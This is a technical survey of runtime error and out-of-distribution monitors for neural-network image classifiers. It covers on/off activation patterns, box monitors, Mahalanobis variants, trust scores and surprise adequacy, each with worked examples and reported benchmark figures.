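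In practice, these diagrams can handle around 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question, and let the others take any value. They measure the effect of neuron $i$ on class $c$ by the size of the derivative $\partial n_c / \partial n_i$, which in the last hidden layer is usually the output weight. In the toy network, class A has the weights (2, 0, 1), so a two-neuron monitor for A would ignore the second neuron. But that neuron raises the score for B, so its activation is the most likely sign that the answer should have been B.

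Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a later version by Olber and colleagues (2023) that stores the patterns as plain arrays instead of diagrams and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel. It also covers convolutional layers, but its purpose is to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### How many errors the patterns reveal

Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on real mistakes made by an MNIST digit classifier with 40 neurons in its last hidden layer. The classifier was 98.81% accurate on validation images, or 119 errors per 10,000. The table gives the results per 10,000 images, with the counts and the share of errors caught calculated from the percentages in the paper.

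| $\gamma$ | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Precision | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 16% |

With each increase in $\gamma$, a warning becomes more likely to be correct, but the monitor misses more errors. At $\gamma = 0$ it catches about two thirds of the errors and raises 684 false alarms. At $\gamma = 2$ it raises only 41 false alarms but misses 100 of the 119 errors. The better setting depends on what a warning triggers. If a person reviews each flagged image, the 766 images flagged at $\gamma = 0$ may be acceptable, but 684 false alarms would be far too many if each one made a car brake.

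Subtracting each row from the one above shows how the error rate changes with distance from the recorded patterns:

| Hamming distance to the nearest recorded pattern | Images | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises steeply with distance, which is direct evidence that errors accompany departures in this network. Using distance as the score and counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for detecting errors. But each of the 37 errors in the first row has exactly the same pattern as a training image that the network correctly assigned to the class it now wrongly predicts, so no choice of $\gamma$ can catch them. A measure that uses the size of the activations might detect some of them.

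These results come from one small network on an easy dataset. Cheng and colleagues also used the validation images both to choose $\gamma$ and to report results, which may slightly overstate the monitor's performance. They did not check how many of the same errors could have been detected from low softmax confidence.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor suits safety certification because its warnings are always genuine. A flagged pattern does always lie outside the comfort zone, but the network's answer may still be right. Even at $\gamma = 2$, about two thirds of the flagged answers were correct. They also suggest a use that does not require judging single answers. If 0.6% of validation images trigger a warning but the share is much higher on the road, the inputs have probably changed and the network may need an update.

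### Traffic signs

The second experiment used a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with an error rate of 3.27% on validation images. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign only, and it covered a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. They published these figures:

| $\gamma$ | Flagged, as a share of images | Wrong, as a share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|
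| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages don't give the share of errors caught, because their denominators differ. The monitor covers a single class, whereas the 3.27% error rate covers all 43.

The table again shows precision rising with $\gamma$, but the sample was probably very small. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images. In that case, the monitor flagged 79 images at $\gamma = 0$, of which 8 were misclassified, and 11 images at $\gamma = 3$, of which 6 were misclassified. False alarms would then have fallen from 71 to 5 while the monitor missed only two more errors, a much better trade-off than on the digits. But 6 out of 11 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 79%, so the reported precision of 54.54% at $\gamma = 3$ is very uncertain.

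### From patterns to boxes

On/off patterns discard the size of each activation, so they miss extreme values such as the one that the input (20, 19) produces in the toy network. Using more than one bit per neuron can remedy this. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits to record which of four intervals the value falls in. However, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the four intervals are coded in order as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are not neighbours, differ in one.

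Another remedy is to store the smallest and largest value that each neuron takes on the reference inputs. For neuron $i$ with activation $h_i(x)$, the allowed range runs from

$$m_i = \min_x h_i(x) - \delta \quad\text{to}\quad M_i = \max_x h_i(x) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin. The monitor raises a warning if any neuron leaves its range. With two neurons the allowed region is a rectangle, and with more it is a higher-dimensional box. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build such boxes separately for each class from correctly classified training inputs, with no margin by default. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, however large the training set is. On MNIST, their monitor took 8 seconds to train on four layers, while the on/off monitor took 48 seconds on one. The on/off monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

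Another group, which included one of the inventors of the on/off monitor, independently came up with boxes as a way to help prove that a network never gives an unsafe output. Proving this for every possible image is usually infeasible, but proving it for every hidden state inside a box involves only the later layers. The proof holds only for hidden states inside the box, so a monitor has to check each new input. A warning means that the proof does not apply, but the answer may still be right.

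### Empty space inside a box

A box often encloses regions that no training input reached, and errors can fall there. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an invented example. A layer with two neurons produces these hidden states for four objects that the network correctly assigns to class 1: (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The network also assigns two class-2 objects to class 1, with hidden states (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381).

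A single box around the four correct states runs from 0.078 to 0.79 in one direction and from 0.062 to 0.71 in the other. Both errors lie inside it, in the gap between the two lower states and the two upper ones. If we draw one box around the lower pair and another around the upper pair, both errors fall outside the boxes. The on/off monitor would miss both errors, as the single box does, because all six states have the pattern 11.

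Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the hidden states of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They use *k*-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of $k$ centres, and increase $k$ until the next increase would reduce the squared distances to the centres by less than a chosen fraction $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ gives more and tighter boxes, with one box per training input in the extreme case. If the boxes are too tight, the monitor rejects ordinary new inputs, much as it does at $\gamma = 0$.

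When the monitor accepts a wrong answer, Henzinger and colleagues attribute this to boxes that are too coarse. They assume that inputs of different classes produce different hidden states near the output, so no training input of the predicted class should have a state similar to that of the misclassified input. This explanation works for errors in the empty space, as in the invented example. But an error can also lie among the correct states of the predicted class, as in the toy network, and tighter boxes can then exclude it only by excluding the correct states too.

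Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes around the hidden states of misclassified training inputs. The verdict on a new state is "accept" if it lies inside a "correct" box and outside every "error" box, "uncertain" if it lies inside both kinds, and "reject" if it lies outside all the correct boxes. Because this monitor learns partly from labelled mistakes, it no longer measures only departure from the value ranges of correctly classified inputs.

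The error boxes can only change "accept" to "uncertain", since the monitor already rejects anything outside the correct boxes. In the MNIST experiment, there were usually no uncertain verdicts, at least once the clusters were small enough, so the error boxes seem to have added little to the well-tuned monitors. They were also built from few examples. With a training accuracy of 99.76%, the network misclassified only about 144 of the 60,000 training images, spread over ten classes. Wu and colleagues take the lack of overlap between correct and error boxes as a sign that the network separates right and wrong answers well, but they also warn that boxes around single states would show the same lack of overlap and be useless.

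### What the box monitors had to detect

Neither of these papers isolates ordinary errors. Henzinger and colleagues used four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing), CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. They trained each network on some of a dataset's classes, tested it on all of them, and counted a warning as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong. The network is always wrong about images from held-out classes, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the correct warnings include images from unknown classes as well as misclassified images of known classes.

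The proportions of this mixture vary greatly. With five known classes on MNIST, about half of the 10,000 test images come from unknown classes. The network is about 99% accurate on the rest, so it makes about 50 ordinary errors, and unknown classes account for about 99% of the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% depending on the number of classes. If a network with nine known classes was at the bottom of that range, it would have made about 2,600 ordinary errors, compared with 1,000 images from the unknown class. A single detection rate for all wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of how well a method detects ordinary errors, and Henzinger and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They describe finding errors that do not come from novelty as a separate task, "failure prediction".

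In their experiments, watching more layers and warning whenever any layer's state was outside its boxes produced more warnings, most of them correct. On MNIST with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms. Adding the known classes' test images to the monitor's reference data also eliminated them and often barely reduced detection, which suggests that many of the false alarms came from boxes built on too little data. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if no further input of a known class could enlarge the boxes, every warning would be correct, though the monitor could still miss a wrong answer whose state was inside a box.

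Wu and colleagues tested their monitor on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. The monitor rarely rejected correct answers but missed many of the inputs it should have caught, although they report that the misses could be greatly reduced. Their network was 99.24% accurate on the digits, so only about 76 of the more than 10,000 inputs the monitor should have rejected were misclassified digits. The results therefore mainly describe how well the boxes separate digits from clothing.

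*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the other task a formal definition. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the model's *scope* is the set of inputs where the two agree:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect monitor flags every input outside $D_f$ and no input inside it. If retraining changes the classifier's mistakes, it also changes which inputs the monitor should flag, even when the data stay the same. By this definition, Cheng and colleagues ran the right kind of test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction and calls out-of-distribution detection "at best, a rough proxy for actual model errors". It also mentions hybrid monitors that combine boxes with Gaussian distributions and that their developers evaluated on errors.

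### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

A plain box monitor gives the same warning whether one neuron is barely outside its range or hundreds are far outside. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a Gaussian-based monitor from 2021 that warns only when the number of violations exceeds a limit. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes two graded scores. One counts the neurons outside their ranges, and the other adds up how far outside they are. Both compare the input with every box of the predicted class and keep the lowest result.

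Take the two boxes from the example of Wu and colleagues and a new input with the hidden state (0.58, 0.56), which the network assigns to class 1. Both values lie below the upper box, by 0.11 and 0.05, so the count is 2 and the distance is 0.16. The lower box is further away. For the misclassified state (0.389, 0.381), the lower box is the nearer one, with a count of 2 again but a distance of 0.386. The count treats the two inputs as equally unusual, while the distance ranks the error as more unusual. (Other detectors measure continuous distances without any boxes.)

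The method also covers convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of activations, one for every position in the image. Storing a range for every position would make the monitor sensitive to where an object appears, so Yahiaoui and colleagues summarize each filter by the share of positions where it is active, its smallest value and its largest value. They scale these two values and the last hidden state to remove differences in overall magnitude. They acknowledge that this makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in magnitude, which is a drawback if unfamiliar objects mainly produce weaker activations, as Dietterich and Guyer propose.

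They cluster the training inputs by how active each filter is, then draw boxes around the full set of summaries. In networks without convolutional layers, they cluster by the Hamming distance between on/off patterns, so this version combines on/off patterns with value ranges. Inputs with similar patterns pass through nearly the same linear function, and a box around them tends to contain less empty space.

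A final variant uses the boxes of all classes. If $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ and $a(x, k)$ is the score against that class's boxes, the combined score is

$$\text{Agg}(x) = \sum_k p_k\, a(x,k).$$

Suppose the network gives class A a probability of 0.88 and class B 0.12. An input that lies inside a box for A but violates ten ranges for B gets a score of 0 from A's boxes alone and 1.2 from the combined formula. The combined score therefore rises when the network is unsure, even if the hidden state is normal for the predicted class. Because the score partly measures confidence, its results do not show how well departures alone detect misclassification.

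Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the scores on OpenOOD, a public benchmark, with ResNet image classifiers. They tested only whether the scores detect images from other datasets, not whether they detect the classifier's wrong answers. "Far" images, such as house numbers or textures for a CIFAR classifier, differ strongly from the training data. "Near" images resemble the training data but show other classes. The table gives the AUROC for telling both kinds from ordinary test images, using the version of the scores that counts violations.

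| Training data | Far, predicted class only | Far, combined | Near, predicted class only | Near, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

On far images, a combined score performed best on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and the box scores ranked above all other methods on CIFAR-10. SCALE, a method that rescales activations, did better on ImageNet-1K. On near images from the three larger datasets, some other method was slightly ahead each time. The combined formula made no real difference on CIFAR-10 and helped most on the two ImageNet datasets, which have many more classes to confuse. On two transformer networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the combined count score had the highest AUROC for near images, at 0.823 and 0.830.

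The best layers to monitor depended on how unfamiliar the images were. On CIFAR-100, boxes for the last hidden layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.835 for far images and 0.796 for near ones. Adding summaries from the last three convolutional layers in each block of the network raised the AUROC to 0.900 for far images but lowered it to 0.771 for near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which near images share with the training data, so the extra ranges mostly add noise. Ordinary misclassified images also share these low-level features because they come from the same source as the training data, so a monitor tuned to detect far images may be poor at detecting errors.

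## Measuring departures with distances and densities

Distance and density scores compare a new input's hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden states of a reference set, usually the training data, and return a single number without using boxes. Some compare it with the mean of each class, some compare it with the nearest training states, and others estimate how densely the training states are packed around it.

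A hidden state can look suspicious because it lies far from all the training states or because it lies between two classes. An image from another dataset may well produce a state far from all the training states. A handwritten 4 that the network mistakes for a 9 is more likely to produce a state between the fours and the nines, which may not be far from either group.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a hidden state lies from each class mean, relative to how much hidden states normally vary in that direction. From the $N$ training inputs they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix that all classes share,

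$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top,$$

which records how much each neuron varies around its class mean and how the neurons vary together. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$D(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the hidden states of class A have mean (5, 3). The neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Two new states, (9, 3) and (5, 5), have Euclidean (straight-line) distances of 4 and 2 from the mean, so (9, 3) is more unusual by this measure. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by that neuron's variance and sums the results, which gives $4^2/4 = 4$ for (9, 3) and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for (5, 5). By this measure (5, 5) is more unusual, because its deviation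 of 2 on the second neuron is four standard deviations, while the deviation of 4 on the first neuron is only two.

Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a result from statistics. If the hidden states of every class followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class would have exactly the form that softmax computes. A softmax output layer does not imply that the hidden states are Gaussian, because it can work with hidden states of any distribution. But their experiments offer some support, since assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean matched the network's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers.

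A misclassified image is therefore probably nearest to the mean of a wrong class, as in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues. The score measures distance from all the training data and does not use the network's answer or how close the runner-up class is.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated images of house numbers from ordinary test images with an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for softmax confidence. Shifting each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance and taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 0.991. Lee and colleagues tuned these two steps on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images from the outlier dataset itself, but a deployed system would rarely have such outliers to tune on. When they tuned on adversarial images in place of the outliers, the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers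 fell from 0.984 to 0.844, still above the 0.795 of softmax confidence. Their detection experiments cover out-of-distribution and adversarial images but not misclassified ordinary images.

### Directions that carry no information

The Mahalanobis distance is $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is the new state's deviation in direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on images from CIFAR-10, which look similar but show other classes. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups deviated about equally in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these directions that their total obscured the difference, and the AUROC was only 0.750.

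Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a background distance. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is

$$\min_c\left[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\right].$$

In the example, with equally large classes, the overall mean is (5, 6). The overall variance is 4 on the first neuron and 9.25 on the second, where the gap between the classes adds to the spread. The state (9, 3) has a score of 4 − 4.97 = −0.97, the same as the class mean (5, 3), because the two classes do not differ on the first neuron and the state's deviation there cancels out. The state (5, 5) has a score of 15.9, which is nearly its full distance.

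The correction raised the AUROC of the plain distance, but it barely beat softmax confidence on the two image tasks. These results are for networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
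| Genomic sequences | Other genomic sequences | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative distance's advantage over the plain distance mostly disappeared in networks that were pretrained on a much larger dataset and then fine-tuned on the task. One such vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, reached 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves fewer uninformative directions. They did not test ordinary misclassifications.

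The correction also removes from the relative score any departure in a direction that the classes share, however large. The state (45, 3) is far from the training data, with a plain distance of 400, but its relative distance is again −0.97. The relative score measures how well a state fits one class compared with the data as a whole, so it falls between a measure of distance and a measure of class membership.

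The covariance is also hard to estimate in many dimensions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If a layer has 512 neurons, as in the ResNet of Lee and colleagues, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse, because 500 points cannot vary in 512 independent directions. Sharing one matrix across all classes avoids this, but the matrix still has 131,328 separate entries to estimate from 50,000 images. Errors in the smallest variances distort the result most because the formula divides by them. If the true variance in some direction is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, that direction counts twice as much as it should.

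*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the relative distance also works less well in high dimensions for this reason. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the covariance matters. Adjusting the covariance raised the plain distance's AUROC on similar-looking unfamiliar images from 0.688 to 0.798, averaged over four comparisons on the OpenOOD benchmark, and also improved the relative distance.

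More training can make the plain distance worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the genomics classifier of Ren and colleagues improved from 82.2% to 85.7% test accuracy, the plain distance's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar sequences dropped from 0.662 to 0.531, while the relative distance improved.

### The length of the hidden state

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the plain distance works well for some networks and badly for others of similar accuracy. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and tested on NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy wrongly accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images, while SwinV2-B, with 87.1% accuracy, accepted 58.2%.

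They traced the difference to the length of the hidden states, $\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. If hidden states with many neurons were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary. For example, 1,024 independent neurons with mean 0 and variance 1 give lengths of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian model, both within and between classes. Short hidden states had small distances and long ones had large distances, whether or not the image was familiar.

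Single-colour images, which should be easy to detect, often passed as ordinary because they activate the network weakly. This complicates Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, because if unfamiliar objects weaken the activations, the plain Mahalanobis distance may rate them as more typical. Müller and Hein also dispute that unfamiliar inputs generally produce shorter hidden-state vectors.

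Their remedy is to scale every hidden state to length 1,

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|_2},$$

before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. SwinV2-B then accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images instead of 58.2%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average share wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. Only three networks got worse, including two whose hidden states already had well-behaved lengths.

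Scaling also spread false alarms across more classes. With the plain distance, the 5% of ordinary images that SwinV2-B's detector rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, which suggests that the shared covariance fitted some classes much better than others. After scaling, the rejected images came from 728 classes.

Mahalanobis++ cannot detect a state that is unusual only in its length. The states (5, 3) and (10, 6) become identical after scaling, although (10, 6) is six standard deviations from the mean of A on the second neuron. Like the plain distance, the method measures how far a state lies from the nearest class, but it uses only the state's direction. Müller and Hein tested it on images from outside the training classes, so the gains are weak evidence about how well it detects ordinary errors.

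### Nearest neighbours and the trust score

Neighbour scores avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new state with individual training states. The neighbours' labels and distances give different information. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) use labels in their deep k-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the closest training inputs at the network's intermediate layers. If seven of ten neighbours belong to the predicted class, the agreement is 70%, however far away the neighbours are. Label agreement therefore measures position between classes. Because the method uses several layers, it also scores part of the input's path. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) report in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that the method improved robustness to adversarial attacks and gave more realistic estimates of uncertainty.

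Sun and colleagues (2022) use the distance to the neighbours instead, after scaling all hidden states to length 1. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the scaled states in the same order, so the method resembles the library networks of Lee (2019). It measures distance from all the training data, regardless of class. In the comparison by Müller and Hein, it wrongly accepted 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average over the 44 networks, slightly fewer than softmax confidence did but far more than Mahalanobis++.

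Jiang and colleagues designed the *trust score* specifically to detect wrong answers. For each class, they first discard a fraction $\alpha$ of the training inputs, those in the sparsest regions, as likely outliers. Let $d_c(x)$ be the distance from a new input $x$ to the nearest remaining input of class $c$, and $\hat y$ the network's answer. The trust score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c\neq \hat y} d_c(x)}{d_{\hat y}(x)}.$$

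A score of 3 means that the nearest other class is three times as far away as the predicted class. A score below 1 means that another class is closer. The score measures the input's position between classes and, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, takes the network's prediction into account.

On five small benchmark datasets with few dimensions, and for three types of classifier, more of the inputs with the lowest trust scores were misclassified than of those with the lowest confidence from the classifier itself. In a test on handwritten digits, this advantage shrank as training made the network more accurate.

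Those results are only limited evidence about hidden states, because two of the three classifier types, random forests and logistic regression, have no hidden layers, and the distances were between raw inputs. When Jiang and colleagues computed distances between hidden states instead, for image networks trained on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence. They describe CIFAR-100, where the network was only 70.5% accurate, as "essentially a negative result". They skipped the outlier filter and compressed the layers to 20 dimensions to save time, but they report that tuning the filter did not help.

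In many dimensions, distances within a class and across classes can become nearly equal, which may explain part of this. Suppose the means of two classes differ along only one neuron, by 6 units, and all neurons vary independently within each class with variance 1. With two neurons, the typical distance between two inputs is 2 within a class and 6.3 across classes, a ratio of about 3. With 512 neurons, the distances are 32 and 32.6, and the ratio is 1.02. Real hidden states are less extreme because they vary mainly along a few directions. Jiang and colleagues prove that their filter's accuracy depends on that smaller number of directions when the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

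They also prove that, given enough data and well-separated classes, a sufficiently low trust score implies that the network disagrees with the best possible classifier. As they acknowledge, this isn't a guarantee about errors. Where two classes overlap, even the best classifier makes mistakes, and a network that makes the same mistakes can receive high trust scores. A later method, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines similarity to neighbours from every class with the classifier's output probabilities, so it no longer measures hidden-state position alone.

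### Surprise adequacy

Software testers face the related problem of choosing test inputs that are likely to expose faults. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, propose choosing inputs by how much their activations differ from those of the training data. They define a likelihood version and a distance version of this measure.

The likelihood version estimates how densely the training states fill the space. It places a small Gaussian bump $K$ on each of the $n$ training states that the network assigned to the predicted class, averages the bumps at the new state, and takes the negative logarithm:

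$$\text{LSA}(h) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K(h-h_i)\right).$$

Suppose one neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 6 on the training inputs, and the bumps have a standard deviation of 1. New activations of 2 and 4 are equally far from the mean of 3, but their surprise values are 1.5 and 3.3, because 2 matches a training activation while 4 lies midway between 2 and 6. The surprise value measures how rare the state is for the predicted class, without comparing it to other classes.

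The distance version is a ratio,

$$\text{DSA}(h) = \frac{\|h-h_a\|}{\|h_a-h_b\|},$$

where $h_a$ is the nearest training state that the network assigned to the predicted class, and $h_b$ is the training state nearest to $h_a$ that it assigned to any other class. Kim and colleagues intend it to give high values near class boundaries.

They tested surprise on ordinary mistakes. Their networks misclassified 69 MNIST test images (99.31% accuracy) and 1,773 CIFAR-10 test images (82.27% accuracy). They sorted the test images by surprise and measured accuracy on growing sets, starting with the least surprising images. They used sets grown in random order as the baseline. Accuracy fell as they added images with higher surprise. This is good evidence that departures accompany errors, but random order is a weak baseline. Sorting by softmax confidence would also have done better than random order,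 so the test does not show whether surprise finds errors that confidence misses.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, re-tested both versions on MNIST. They reproduced part of the original results on detecting unusual inputs, using adversarial and corrupted digits rather than ordinary mistakes. They also found that surprise values can depend heavily on the random weights a network starts training from, even when accuracy stays similar. They then reviewed 15 papers that used surprise adequacy in experiments. In those that compared it with new methods for tasks such as ranking test inputs, the new methods did better, as one would expect from papers proposing them.

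Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, included surprise adequacy in a replication study of methods that rank inputs by how likely the network is to misclassify them. As the title indicates, simple methods gave good results. The distance version of surprise adequacy is also slow to compute because it compares every new input with all the training inputs. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that the company Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because the calculations did not scale to its data.

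The most favourable later result comes from a thesis, *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations* (Marhaba, 2022), which applied a variant of the likelihood version to classifiers of clothing images. Rejecting inputs with unlikely activations removed up to 70–90% of misclassifications, often with little loss of correct answers. Marhaba had attacked, rotated or shifted the misclassified images, so they also differed from the training images. The rate for ordinary test images could be much lower.

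### The choice of layer and reference set

A score that works at one layer can fail at another. Kim and colleagues used likelihood-based surprise to detect MNIST images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The AUROC was above 0.99 at three earlier layers, but at the last hidden layer it was 0.38, which is worse than guessing, because the altered images scored as less surprising than ordinary ones. Distance-based surprise had an AUROC of 0.99 at that same layer.

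No layer was best for every attack. On CIFAR-10, likelihood-based surprise had an AUROC of 0.93 at an early layer and 0.59 at the last hidden layer for one attack, but 0.63 at the first layer and almost 1 at the last for another. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected unfamiliar and adversarial images better than the final one, but Müller and Hein note that most work since then on the Mahalanobis distance uses only the last hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues say that the trust score generally works better with later layers, but the choice made little difference in their image experiments. Choosing a layer by trial requires examples of the failures to be detected.

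The reference set involves a similar choice. Lee and colleagues group training states by true label, whereas Kim and colleagues group them by the network's answer. Suppose the network misclassifies a training image of a 4 as a 9. Grouping by answer puts that image's hidden state in the reference set for 9s, so a new 4 with a similar state will look like an ordinary 9. The on/off monitor of Cheng and colleagues avoids this by recording only correctly classified inputs. Networks that make almost no training errors have few misclassified states, but a single one can distort a neighbour score.

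Weiss and colleagues tried building the reference set from the least surprising training inputs first. Other variants sampled inputs at random or dropped near-duplicates. Scoring with the smaller reference sets was much faster and gave comparable results, so it isn't necessary to store every training input.

### Far from everything or between two classes

The table shows the scores for four hidden states from the two-neuron example, all of which the network assigns to class A. For simplicity, the last two columns use the class means in place of individual training states. A low value is suspicious for the trust score, and a high value is suspicious for the other scores.

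| Hidden state | Position | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Trust score | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Between A and B | 16 | 15.9 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| (5, 1) | Beyond A, away from B | 16 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| (9, 3) | To one side of A | 4 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| (45, 3) | Far from both | 400 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 6.67 |

If the network answers A but the truth is B, the error is more plausible at (5, 5), between the classes, than at (5, 1). The Mahalanobis distance is the same for both states, but the trust score at (5, 5) is half that at (5, 1). The trust score is lowest at (45, 3), because that state is far away and almost equally distant from both classes. A trust score near 1 can therefore mean that an input lies between two classes or far from all of them. The Mahalanobis distance would distinguish these cases.

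Distance-based surprise also gives (5, 5) and (5, 1) the same score, although it is meant to find inputs near class boundaries. Its denominator is the gap between the classes measured from the reference state, not from the new input. With many training states, the reference state for (5, 5) would lie on the side of A that faces B, which would shorten the gap and raise the score somewhat, but the score would still mainly measure distance from the predicted class.

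*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tested this distinction in practice by comparing 16 detectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using inputs that were ambiguous between classes, adversarial, corrupted or invalid. For each kind of input, some detectors did particularly well, but covering all four kinds required several detectors.

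## How an input's path through the layers relates to its class

Kim and colleagues found that the best layer for detecting an altered image depended on the attack. A detector that uses the whole path does not have to choose a layer. But using the whole path only helps if earlier hidden states contain information about the class, or about how familiar the input is, that the last hidden state lacks.

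### How the classes separate

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured class separation at every layer. Their measure is the ratio of within-class to between-class spread that Papyan and colleagues used for neural collapse, without the division by the number of classes:

$$D = \text{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}).$$

A low $D$ means that the classes are well separated. He and Su found that each layer of a trained network multiplies $D$ by roughly the same factor $\rho$, which is below 1:

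$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0.$$

If the starting value $D_0$ is 16 and $\rho$ is 0.5, $D$ falls to 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 over the next five layers. This pattern emerges gradually during training.

The law describes an average over all inputs. $D$ can fall at every layer while a few inputs move toward the mean of a wrong class, so the law does not show which inputs the network will misclassify.

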